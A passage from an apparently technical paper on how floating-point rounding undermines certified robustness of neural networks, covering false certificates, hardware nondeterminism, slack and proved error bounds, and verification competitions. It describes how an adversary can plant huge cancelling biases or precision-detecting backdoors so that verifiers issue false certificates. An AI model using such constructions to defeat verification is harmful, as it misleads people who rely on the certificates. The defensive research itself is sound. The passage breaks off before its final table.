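| MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 1/16 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3,000,000 | 1/4 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4,000,000 | 1/4 | 370 | 7.9% |

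The certified images are unmodified test images, and the counterexamples to their certificates also have ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so restricting the system to such images would not have helped. The true numbers of false certificates may be considerably higher, because the attack follows the gradients of the float64 network and uses float32 only to classify the results. A search aimed directly at the rounding errors might find more. The share of certificates found to be false rises from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but the bias, the perturbation bound and the network all change at once, so the table can't show which is responsible.

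### Two readings of the same experiments

These results suggest that rounding poses little risk to someone who trains a network in the usual way, runs it in float32 and certifies 8-bit images at ε = 0.141 or more. Murray accepts this and considers an exact certifier sound "in this practical sense" for the three original networks with those inputs and perturbation bounds.

But the certificates held up only because the rounding errors were tiny, and the certifier does not check their size. It uses the weight matrices, the scores and ε, which are identical or almost identical to the originals in the altered networks, so it issues nearly the same number of certificates. Neither its output nor the test accuracy, which barely changed, distinguishes a CIFAR-10 network on which a thorough search refuted no certificates from one on which the same search refuted 370.

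Which reading matters more depends mainly on where the network came from. Developers who trained it themselves can reasonably rely on the first reading, but someone who downloaded it cannot, because its supplier chose the weights. A bias of one million would be easy to spot on inspection. Running the altered network in float64 would also expose it, since the scores would shift about a million times more than usual. However, the certificate includes neither check, and an attacker can make inspection harder. Jia and Rinard used similarly extreme constants in the network they built to fool CROWN, and noted that an attacker could hide them by spreading the scaling over several layers, each with a harmless-looking factor such as 0.1 or 10.

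### Why the same network gives different outputs on different machines

Murray's counterexamples each involve only one way of running the network. In practice, one machine may compute the scores used in a certificate while another classifies x′, and each has its own rounding errors.

The order of addition is a common cause of the difference. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. If the computer subtracts 5 from 4 first, it gets −1, and adding 7 gives 6. A neural network contains thousands of long sums, and the hardware and software determine how their terms are grouped.

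In tests on 75 combinations of hardware, a fixed network gave up to 26 different outputs for the same input. On ordinary processors, the differences depended on the width of the vector instructions, which determines how many numbers the processor adds at once. On graphics processors (GPUs), the software chose between several convolution algorithms by timing each of them once at the start. A brief load on the machine could change which algorithm it chose, and 39 of the 99 GPU outputs were not repeatable even on the same machine. One GPU gave four different outputs in 33 runs. A certificate for such a system has to hold for every output the machine might produce, not just the one the certifier received.

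GPUs can also depart from the rounding rules that the usual error analysis assumes. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs cut off digits where IEEE 754 would round to the nearest number, and the details vary between generations. Software may also run a nominal float32 calculation in TF32, which rounds the inputs to each multiplication to float16's precision. Murray's theory does not cover such hardware-specific behaviour.

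### How large the differences are

In true float32, the differences are almost universal but seldom change an answer. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small CIFAR-10 network on four Raspberry Pi computers. All four gave identical outputs when they used the same calculation routines. Switching one machine to another set of routines changed the outputs for all 1,000 test images but none of the predicted labels. On average, the two versions agreed in the first 15 of the 23 stored binary digits. A disagreement after the fifteenth digit can amount to about 500 float32 unit roundoffs, far more than the single rounding in the simplest examples.

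Developers usually convert a trained network before they install it on a phone or server. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) tested larger networks, comparing converted versions of four image classifiers and one text classifier with the originals. None of the 34 strict float32 conversions changed a decision on the 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences tested, but the scores differed by up to 0.0045. A certified input with less slack than that could pass the check with one version's scores and fail it with another's.

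Lower precision did change decisions. Rane's results for the image classifiers, each on the same 7,854 images, were:

| Network | Strict float32 | TF32 | float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| DeiT-tiny | 0 | 5 | 11 |

TensorRT, NVIDIA's conversion tool, uses TF32 by default, so a developer who requests float32 and leaves the settings alone gets the changes shown in the TF32 column.

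Other recent experiments show the same divide between float32 and 16-bit formats. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under varied conditions, including different batch sizes. The batch size is the number of texts the network processes together, and it can affect the order of addition. Changing it altered no labels in float32, but in bfloat16 it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability between classes and changed some labels, mostly those with small margins. Moving from float32 to bfloat16 changed about 1% of the labels from one type of classifier and shifted one of its scores by as much as 0.56.

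AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, makes a similar choice when it ranks several candidate structures and returns the best. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compared its choices on a Google TPU and an NVIDIA GPU. With the main part of the network in bfloat16, the difference in its choices between platforms was 13.3 percentage points, after allowing for changes caused by recompiling the program on the GPU alone. In float32, it was 0.3 points. The success rate stayed between 70% and 71% throughout, so monitoring only that figure would not have revealed the change.

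These changed decisions are not false certificates, because an unmodified input whose class changes through rounding alone must have a margin close to zero, and it would fail the Lipschitz check at any useful ε. The important measurement for certification is how far the scores move, since that shift must be compared with the slack. A shift of 0.56 could overturn certificates that a float32 error is too small to overturn.

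Label counts on ordinary test data are also weak evidence about inputs that an adversary has chosen. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to medical images, at most 0.03 per pixel, that left the answer correct on a single GPU but made it wrong when several GPUs shared the work. For networks that take only images, the search succeeded on 21% to 43% of inputs, depending on the network and the system. Distributed systems can also use lower precision in places, so the order of addition may not be the only cause. Even so, these rates make it unsafe to infer from Rane's float32 result that two installations will agree on every input.

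### Making the outputs repeatable

Developers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of addition. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed for one such method. A fixed order lets the certifier and the installed network produce the same score for the same input. But the network still rounds, and its outputs still jump between neighbouring inputs, so a certificate can still be false and fail in the same way on every run.

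Converting the network to 8-bit integers goes further, because integer addition does not round and the order of the additions does not matter as long as the sums fit in the available range. The integer version of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's network gave identical outputs on every machine and with both sets of routines. But the conversion itself rounds the weights and intermediate values coarsely. In Rane's tests, the 8-bit conversions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny that preserved accuracy to within one percentage point still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. Two conversions of ResNet-50 by the same method, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, differed on 3.4% of decisions. An integer network is therefore easier to reproduce, but a certificate for the float32 original does not apply to it.

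## Adding a fixed safety slack

Rounding errors in ordinary float32 networks are tiny, so an obvious precaution is to ask for slightly more slack than the proof requires, enough to cover them. This works well and has almost no downside when the developer knows the network's weights and the inputs are ordinary. But no single constant is large enough for every network, and someone who chooses the weights can make the errors exceed any constant fixed in advance.

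### What each precaution changes in the check

The original check passes an input if m > L × ε for every competing class. The common precautions change it as follows, where τ and γ are small positive constants:

| Precaution | Condition to pass | Slack required, output units |
|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum slack | m − L × ε > τ | τ |
| Certify at a larger ε than is claimed | m > L × (ε + γ) | L × γ |
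| Subtract a constant from the certified radius | m/L − γ > ε | L × γ |
| Compute in higher precision | m > L × ε | 0 |
| Train at a larger radius | m > L × ε | 0 |

Enlarging ε by γ is equivalent to reducing the certified radius by γ, because each condition is a rearrangement of the other. A minimum slack is different because it requires the same amount for every class, however fast the margin can fall. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, the slack was 0.6 against B and 0.9 against C. That answer passes if the minimum slack is 0.5. It fails if ε is enlarged by 0.1, because L is 12 for class C and the required slack is then 12 × 0.1 = 1.2.

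The constant must also be large enough to change the stored value of ε. In float16, 0.3 + 0.0001 rounds to the same number as 0.3, so a program that computes the enlarged ε in that format runs the original check.

Higher precision reduces the errors without changing the condition. How much it helps depends on which calculation becomes more precise. Using float64 or exact arithmetic in the certifier does not remove the network's own rounding error. If the certifier also recomputes the scores at x in float64, it removes almost all of the error at x, but the deployed float32 network still classifies x′ with its usual error.

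Szász and colleagues make the same point about verifiers in general. They built networks with backdoors that detect the order or precision of the machine's operations and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoors.

Running the installed network in float64 instead of float32 shrinks the errors at both x and x′ by a factor of about 500 million. This helps an ordinary network, although Murray still found float64 counterexamples at very small distances. An attacker can cancel this gain by choosing a larger bias. A bias of 5.4 × 10¹⁴ leaves gaps of 1/16 between neighbouring float64 numbers, the same as a bias of one million does in float32.

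Training at a larger radius than the one used for certification changes the network but not the check. Murray trained networks on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, at a radius of 0.4 and certified them at 0.3. An input that meets the training target has a certified radius of at least 0.4, so its slack at ε = 0.3 is at least 0.1 in radius units.

Not every input meets the target. At 0.3, the exact check certifies 86.2% of test answers for the 62-class EMNIST network and 77.8% for the 47-class one. Certified radii therefore lie on both sides of 0.3, so by the earlier continuity argument some inputs still pass the check with almost no slack.

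### How large the slack has to be

As derived earlier, x′ can refute a certificate only if r(x) − r(x′), the difference between the rounding errors in the two margins, is at least the slack plus the conservatism. An input that passes now has slack greater than τ, and the conservatism is never negative, so x′ cannot refute the certificate if

r(x) − r(x′) ≤ τ

A fixed slack τ is sound if it covers the network's numerical error for every competing class, every input x that the certifier may receive, and every x′ within ε of x. If the certifier also rounds its own calculation, τ must cover that error too. If the certifier enlarges ε by γ instead, L × γ must cover the same errors, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A smaller slack might still be safe when the Lipschitz constant is conservative, but a tight constant leaves little extra margin.

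Testing can show that a constant is too small but not that it is large enough, because the largest error seen on 10,000 test images is only a lower limit on the largest error possible. The error that matters may occur at an x′ that nobody has run. If several machines run the network, the condition must hold for every pairing of them.

### Why no constant works for every network

The worst-case rounding error in a long sum of products depends on the number and size of the products. It can therefore grow with the number of inputs or neurons, the magnitude of the input values, and any large intermediate value, even one that later cancels.

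Even in ordinary data, larger inputs can make a fixed slack too small. In the attacks by Jin and colleagues, the error in the certified radius was about 10⁻¹⁵ for the random linear classifiers, but about a hundred times larger for an MNIST image with pixel values up to 255. A slack of 10⁻¹⁴, about ten times the error for the random classifiers, would have been too small for that image.

Cancellation can make the errors arbitrarily large. The toy classifier from the previous section computed its margin as (x + 1) − 1. If 1 is replaced with 2²⁴ (16,777,216), the margin becomes (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic this is still x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In float32, however, numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart. At the smallest float32 number above 1, the sum rounds up and the computed margin is 2, so the certified radius is also 2. At x = 1, about 0.0000001 away, the sum rounds down,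 the margin is 0 and the classifier gives the other answer.

Subtracting 0.1 from this radius doesn't help, because it leaves 1.9. A percentage reduction doesn't help either, since even a 90% cut leaves a radius of 0.2. Subtracting a larger constant also fails if 2²⁴ is replaced with a large enough number.

Jin and colleagues report that they could easily construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples inside the computed radius minus 0.1. They give no success rate for this attack, so this result shows only that such classifiers exist. To measure how large the error in the radius can become, they also set every weight to 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, and the bias and every input value to 3.3 × 10⁹. With up to 1,000 inputs, the error reached about 1,000.

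That number is tiny relative to the radius, which is about 3 × 10¹⁶ with 1,000 inputs, so the relative error is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The radius is also some 300,000 times the length of the input vector, and nobody would request a certificate for changes that large. The case rules out a universal constant in radius units, but it is weak evidence about the constant that an ordinary classifier needs.

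Rescaling can also defeat an absolute tolerance on the scores, because multiplying the last layer by a constant multiplies the margin, the slack and the rounding errors by the same factor. In the network Jia and Rinard built to fool CROWN, the winning class led by only 10⁻⁷, so requiring a lead of at least 0.001 would have caught it. But they pointed out that the network's designer could multiply the scores by 10⁷ and clip them to the range from −2 to 2. The lead would then be 1, which looks normal, and the rounding errors would grow to a similar size.

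Enlarging ε still works when the scores are scaled up, because L and the required slack, L × γ, grow by the same factor. It can fail when a network has large biases that cancel, since these leave L unchanged but can increase the numerical error. In Murray's altered networks, they increased the deviation by a factor of about a million, so a slack of a thousand times the original network's error would have been about a thousand times too small.

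Jia and Rinard warned against verifying a network at ε = 0.1 in order to claim robustness at 0.09999. They reasoned that the verifiers they studied also ran in floating point without any guarantee, so the true robust radius could be much smaller than the verified one. As an example of how badly such a verifier can fail, they cited reports that MIPVerify returned "not a number" on pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed.

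The warning applies less strongly to a Lipschitz certifier that computes exactly, because reducing 0.1 to 0.09999 then leaves a known slack of L × 0.00001. If L is 1 and the network's errors differ by at most 10⁻⁶, this slack is ten times what is needed. The objection still applies to the 10⁻⁶ bound, which someone has to establish.

### A certificate that is wrong by half a unit

The most extreme example comes from randomized smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed a classifier that takes one number x, subtracts 210/255 and adds it back. It outputs class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the result always equals x, so the class is always 1.

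In floating point, the two roundings often change the last digits. The test succeeded on almost every noisy copy of 210/255, because each copy was made by adding a number to 210/255. It succeeded on only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier, which takes the most common class, therefore outputs class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0.

With 100,000 noisy copies, the usual formula certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the input 0 is only 0.82 away. Preventing this false certificate would have required subtracting more than 0.44 from the radius. With the statistical bound that researchers normally use, the radius was 1.9, and the required subtraction was more than 1.08.

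Voráček and Hein extended the construction to CIFAR-10, treated as a two-class problem. They proved that a classifier exists for which smoothing certifies a radius of 3 on each of the first 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They also noted that standard linear layers and ReLUs can implement such a classifier.

Adding a small constant could not have repaired these certificates, because the network's output in floating point differs from its output in exact arithmetic by the whole output range. A Lipschitz network would need extreme weights to behave like this. Voráček and Hein expected the errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small. They put the single-precision rounding error at around 10⁻⁸ per value in each layer, and argued that later layers would not magnify it much because their Lipschitz constants are small by design. That estimate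 is fair when intermediate values are near 1, but with a bias of one million, storing a single value can introduce an error as large as 1/32.

### Tolerances in verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on shared problems. For each problem, a tool either reports that a property holds or supplies a counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers run the counterexample through a reference program and use a tolerance to decide whether to accept it. This tolerance is not safety slack, though the two are easily confused.

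*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports two sets of results because the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. One set accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property in the reference program with no tolerance, and the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

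That millionth raised the number of incorrect results in the main track from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and does not claim to give sound proofs, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. The tolerance allowed more counterexamples to count as valid, and each one could make another tool's claim that the property held count as incorrect. NNV and nnenum also swapped places in the ranking.

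The organisers changed the rule for 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that with a tolerance on the property's constraints, two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because a property can hold exactly as stated but fail when relaxed slightly. Under the new rule, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute another tool's proof. If the output violates the property only within an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools.

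The 10⁻⁴ tolerance keeps a tool from losing points when its arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's. The exact input test and the separate category protect the other tools from counterexamples that work only for a relaxed property. None of these rules adds slack to a "robust" verdict, so they don't protect anyone who relies on one. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still change category with the numerical details, and that using a fixed reference program only makes the outcome repeatable. The tolerance is also absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of each network's output scores.

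According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers in the competition are supposed to reason about the network in real arithmetic, so their verdicts don't have to hold for the network as it runs. Some tools are designed to do more than the competition requires. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers describe it as sound for floating point when it runs on an ordinary processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, but choosing between these formats doesn't add a safety slack.

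### When a fixed slack is a reasonable choice

The constructed cases all depend on unusual weights, huge inputs or a classifier designed to exploit rounding. A developer who trained the network and knows what inputs it will receive can rule these out, and a fixed slack is then an easy way to protect against rounding errors.

The estimate by Voráček and Hein gives a rough idea of how much slack is needed. In a layer of 512 neurons, an error of 10⁻⁸ in every value has a Euclidean norm of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Over twelve such layers, none of which increases the norm of its input, the errors add up to at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The long sums in each layer could make the true errors larger, but even a hundredfold increase would leave them below 0.0003. If L is about 1, enlarging ε by 0.001 would cover these errors.

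For the CIFAR-10 network used earlier to estimate how many inputs are exposed, verified robust accuracy falls by about 90 percentage points per unit of radius. Enlarging ε by 0.001 would therefore cost 0.09 points, or nine of the 10,000 test images. The cost rises steeply in 16-bit formats. Suppose that L is 1, that rounding errors in the margin differ by at most 10⁻⁶ in float32, and that they grow in proportion to the unit roundoff:

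| Format | Largest difference in error | Accuracy lost by reserving it | Images lost, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.00009 points | 0.009 |
| float16 | 0.008 | 0.7 points | 74 |
| bfloat16 | 0.066 | 5.9 points | 590 |

A rough error estimate with a generous safety factor works in float32, where the developer can reserve a thousand times the expected error without losing much accuracy. It is impractical in bfloat16, because reserving even the expected error lowers accuracy by more than the difference between many published methods.

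A fixed slack also helps against hostile inputs, provided that the network is trustworthy. An attacker can still use binary search to find the edge of the certified region, but the search now ends at inputs whose slack is just above τ instead of just above zero, so breaking the certificate takes a numerical error larger than τ. This is a meaningful obstacle for images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits the size of the input. The measurements in HIGGS, the tabular dataset, have no such limit, so a τ chosen from typical inputs may be too small for an extreme one.

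A constant that was large enough when the developer chose it can become too small if the number format or conversion tool changes, or if the network is retrained. Rane's strict float32 conversions shifted scores by up to 0.0045, so a minimum slack of 0.001 would not have covered the difference between two versions of the same network.

Jia and Rinard suggested a network design for which a very loose constant upper bound on the numerical error would be enough. Every activation is a multiple of some number s₀, and every weight is a multiple of s₁, so every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀ × s₁. If that spacing is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

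## Slack computed from a proved error bound

A fixed slack is only as reliable as the estimate of the rounding error behind it. The certifier can instead compute a proven upper bound on the rounding error for each network and input, and require that much slack. Unlike a constant, this bound adapts to large weights, biases and inputs. But the proof has to assume the worst case at every step, so the bound can be far larger than the actual error, in which case the certifier rejects many safe inputs.

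### Interval arithmetic and the certified radius

Jin and colleagues proposed interval arithmetic as a defence against their own attacks. A program that uses it stores each number as an interval, with a lower and an upper endpoint that enclose the true value. To add two intervals, it adds the lower endpoints and rounds down, then adds the upper endpoints and rounds up. To multiply them, it computes all four products of the endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. Each result encloses the exact answer if the inputs enclose their true values, so the final result does too.

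For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 1, 1), its margin at some input is exactly 2, and the computer keeps three decimal places. The exact certified radius is 2/√3, or about 1.1547. Ordinary rounding gives 1.732 for √3 and then 1.155 for the radius, which is too large. Interval arithmetic places √3 between 1.732 and 1.733 and the radius between 1.154 and 1.155. The program reports the lower end, 1.154, which is safe.

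Their theorem generalizes this. If a formula for the certified radius is sound in exact arithmetic, and every operation in it has an interval version that encloses the true result, then the lower end of the computed interval is also a sound radius. They recomputed the radii of their random linear classifiers this way and attacked again. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for every number of inputs, with both rounded and rigorous lengths. They did not test the defence on neural networks.

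The theorem accounts for rounding in the certifier's own calculation, but not for rounding when the classifier runs on x′. For example, the earlier toy classifier computes its margin as (x + 1) − 1 in float32 and returns B unless the margin is above zero. At x = 2⁻²³ both operations are exact, so interval arithmetic doesn't widen the result, and the certified radius is exactly 2⁻²³. But at x′ = 2⁻²⁴, only half that distance away, the sum rounds to 1 and the margin is 0. The classifier therefore returns B, which makes the certificate false even though it was calculated without error.

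The attack's 0% success rate is therefore good evidence for the defence on ordinary linear classifiers, but it doesn't prove that the running classifier is safe. For these classifiers, the lower end is probably far enough below the true radius to also absorb the classifier's own rounding.

### A check that covers both inputs

Murray closes this gap by bounding the network's rounding error directly. Write m(x) for the exact margin against one competing class, as before, and M(x) for the margin that the running network produces. Suppose that M and m differ by at most E_x at the input x, and by at most E_ball at every x′ within ε of x. Then for any such x′:

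M(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L × ε

m(x) ≥ M(x) − E_x

The middle line is the ordinary Lipschitz argument, which holds only in exact arithmetic. The other two lines convert between the running network and exact arithmetic, once at x′ and once at x, and each conversion costs one error bound. Put together, they show that M(x′) is positive whenever

M(x) > L × ε + E_x + E_ball

If this holds for every competing class, the running network gives the same answer at x′ as at x. The sum E_x + E_ball replaces the fixed slack τ. It varies by input and class, and the certifier has to calculate it.

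Any input that passes the new check also passes the original check in exact arithmetic, because M(x) − E_x is never more than m(x). The new check can only withdraw certificates, and those it withdraws include the ones that Murray's searches had refuted.

### Bounding the error layer by layer

A score is a long sum of products, so the calculation starts there. Suppose the sum has n products. The computer rounds each product once when it forms it, and then rounds the running total up to n − 1 times after adding that product in. No product passes through more than n roundings, whatever the order of the additions, so rounding changes its contribution by at most the fraction (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. Adding the bias brings one more rounding, which gives

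κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

The error in the sum is at most κ times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus u times the size of the bias. The bound uses absolute values because positive and negative products can cancel without their rounding errors cancelling.

The same applies to a whole layer. Let |W| be the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The rounding errors that the layer adds to its outputs then have a Euclidean norm of at most κ × ‖|W|‖ times the norm of its input, again apart from the bias. Removing the minus signs can increase the spectral norm considerably. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a norm of 1.41, which rises to 2 without the minus sign. For a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, whose norm is 1, ‖|W|‖ can be as high as 22.6. Norm-preserving networks, which have the tightest Lipschitz constants, may therefore need large rounding allowances.

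The certifier carries two numbers forward through the network. A is an upper bound on the size of the exact signal for any input in the ball, and D is an upper bound on the deviation, measured as a Euclidean norm. A starts at ‖x‖ + ε. D starts at zero, because the certificate covers only inputs that the number format can store exactly. Each layer updates them as follows:

A_new = ‖W‖ × A + ‖b‖

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) × D + κ‖|W|‖ × A + u‖b‖

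The first term of D_new is the error from earlier layers, which this layer can amplify just as it amplifies the signal. The other terms account for the layer's own rounding errors, with a very small allowance for underflow. ReLU adds no rounding error because it only compares a number with zero and either keeps it or replaces it with zero.

Errors can build up quickly in a low-precision format. For eight layers with 128 inputs each, no biases, ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 5 and A = 10, D after the last layer is about 0.003 in float32 and about 85 in float16, which is more than eight times the largest possible signal. Float16's unit roundoff is 8,192 times that of float32, but D is about 28,000 times larger because κ‖|W|‖ is not small in float16, so each layer magnifies the errors from earlier layers.

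The last layer again needs separate treatment, because the check depends on the difference between two scores. The earlier error D affects the margin mostly through the difference of the two output rows, w_i − w_j. But the computer rounds the two scores separately, so the new rounding errors may add instead of cancelling. The bound on those errors uses the length of |w_i| + |w_j|. With the rows (3, 4) and (3, 3) from the first section, the difference has length 1 and the sum has length about 9.2.

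The certifier runs this calculation twice, once from ‖x‖ to get E_x and once from ‖x‖ + ε to get E_ball.

All of this assumes that no number grows too large for the format. The largest float16 number is 65,504, and anything much beyond it becomes infinity. So before it uses a layer's error bound, the certifier checks that

(length of the longest row of W) × (A + D) × (1 + u)ⁿ + (largest bias)

stays below the format's maximum, again with a small allowance for underflow. It also checks that no single product can exceed the maximum. The D in this condition comes from the layers that have already passed, so the argument isn't circular. Each layer passes its overflow check first and then supplies the error bound that the next check needs.

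### One layer with 784 inputs

A single linear layer is simple enough to work out by hand. Let it have 784 inputs, as for an MNIST image, and no bias. The input has norm 10, ε is 0.3, L is 1, and |w_i| + |w_j| also has length 1, the smallest value it can have when L is 1. No earlier layer has introduced any error, so

E_x = κ × 10

E_ball = κ × 10.3

and the required slack is κ × 20.3, with κ = (1 + u)⁷⁸⁵ − 1.

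| Format | κ | Slack required | Margin needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3000000000018 |
| float32 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00095 | 0.30095 |
| float16 | 0.47 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| bfloat16 | 20 | 413 | 413 |

The allowance is negligible in float64 and raises the threshold by about 0.3% in float32. In float16, it is so large that almost no images can be certified. With L = 1 and an input of norm 10, the exact margin can't exceed 10, so an image can be certified only if it points in almost the same direction as the difference between the two output rows.

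These figures are pessimistic because they are computed as if all 785 roundings pushed every product in the most harmful direction. Rounding errors usually cancel in part. If they behaved like coin tosses, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of roundings, which is about 28 here, rather than with the full 785. But a certificate has to cover every x′ in the ball, including one an attacker has picked because its errors do not cancel.

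Enlarging ε by a fixed 0.001, as in the fixed-slack example, would just cover this layer in float32. That would be too little if the input norm were 11, whereas the calculated slack would grow with the norm.

The calculation also accounts for the large cancelling biases that defeated the exact certifier. A vector of 128 biases of one million each has norm 11.3 million, which enters A directly. If |w_i| + |w_j| has norm 1 at the output, the last layer alone adds about 87 to each of E_x and E_ball. In Murray's tests, the check certified nothing for networks altered this way.

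### Measuring the deviation before deployment

The worst-case bound at x is looser than necessary, because x is a known input and anyone can measure the error there by running the network. A developer who wants to certify a test set before releasing a network has time to do this, and Murray gives two ways to use the measurements.

One method replaces the deviation bound at x with a bound based on a measurement. The certifier runs the network in both float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two signals that enter the last layer. The float64 signal also contains rounding errors, so the certifier adds the worst-case bound for float64, which is tiny. By the triangle inequality, the total is a proved bound on the distance between the float32 signal and the exact one. Float64 can represent every float32 weight exactly, so both runs use the same network.

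This can't be done for every x′, since there are far too many to run. But the float64 run at x also measures the signal's size after each layer, which helps tighten the bound for the whole ball. The worst-case recursion assumes that each layer stretches the signal by its full spectral norm. The signal is often much smaller than A, because ReLU replaces many values with zero and a layer's input seldom lies in the direction that the layer stretches most. The signal at x′ differs from the signal at x by at most ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer. The measured size plus this amount, with a small addition for float64's own error, is therefore a valid value for A. It is often much smaller than the worst-case value, which makes every later rounding term smaller.

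Both measurements help in deep networks, but neither would help with the single layer above, where the input's size is already known and there is no earlier error. They also slow certification. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 5.7 milliseconds with the worst-case bounds, 9.9 with the measured deviation at x and 14.3 with measured signal sizes.

### What the guarantee costs on real networks

Murray tested the check in float32 on the three image networks of Tobler and colleagues, on two EMNIST networks and on a group of HIGGS networks. On MNIST, the share of test images certified fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, and using the measurements raised it to 33.0%.

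Verified robust accuracy, which leaves out certified wrong answers, shows the same pattern across the five image networks:

| Network | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case bounds | Deviation measured at x | Signal sizes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
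| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 27.5% |

The sixth network, the widest of those trained on HIGGS, has 1,024 neurons in each of its five hidden layers. The exact check certifies about 82.5% of its answers. The worst-case bounds lower that share by 5.9 percentage points, and the measurements reduce the loss to 1.4 points or less.

CIFAR-10 is clearly the exception, and the size of its network does not explain why. The 62-class EMNIST network has hidden layers of exactly the same sizes, yet it loses less than one point of verified robust accuracy where CIFAR-10 loses 19. The difference lies mainly in the inputs and the perturbation bound. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the original threshold, L × ε, grows with ε. The ratio of the two should therefore indicate how much the rounding allowance matters, and in Murray's measurements it does:

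| Network | Input norm (including ε) divided by ε | Mean rounding allowance divided by mean L × ε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, 512 neurons per layer | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and its norm is typically about 29 after adding ε, while the perturbation bound ε is only 0.141. On average, the allowance more than doubles the margin an image needs, which is roughly equivalent to certifying at ε = 0.295.

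That allowance is far larger than the few millionths estimated earlier from Voráček and Hein's figure. Most of the CIFAR-10 certificates that the check withdraws are therefore probably true. The search among 8-bit images supports this, since it found no counterexample to any of them. These certificates are lost mostly because the allowance is a proved bound instead of an estimate.

Network width also affects how much certification is lost to the worst-case bounds, though less than the inputs do. Murray trained HIGGS networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons per layer. The exact check certified about the same share of answers at each width, but the worst-case bounds lowered that share by 0.42 points at the smallest width and 5.93 points at the largest. The measurements recovered 77% to 83% of the loss. Part of the loss may come from the training, because Murray trained and certified these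 networks at the same radius of 0.1, which can leave many inputs just above the threshold.

In float64, the check certified the same test inputs as the exact check on every network. For networks of this size, a developer who can run in float64 can therefore have a sound certificate without losing accuracy. In float16, the check certified nothing, even with measurements, although float16 is where rounding does the most harm and where a proof would be most useful.

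### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich, is the main alternative claimed to account for the network's own rounding. Its fastest component, GPUPoly, runs the DeepPoly method on graphics processors. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), GPUPoly represents the numbers in its bounds as intervals and rounds their ends outwards. It also widens every term of a sum to the next representable number, because the network may add the terms in a different order. These precautions double the memory needed and more than double the number of operations.

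GPUPoly assumes that the network runs in the same format as its own analysis. ERAN normally runs the analysis in float64, so its certificates are for a float64 network. When Murray made it run in float32, the errors of the analysis itself compounded until it verified almost nothing except on MNIST. To get a fairer comparison, Murray modified GPUPoly to do its analysis in float64 but widen each product by a float32 rounding error. The table gives verified robust accuracy:

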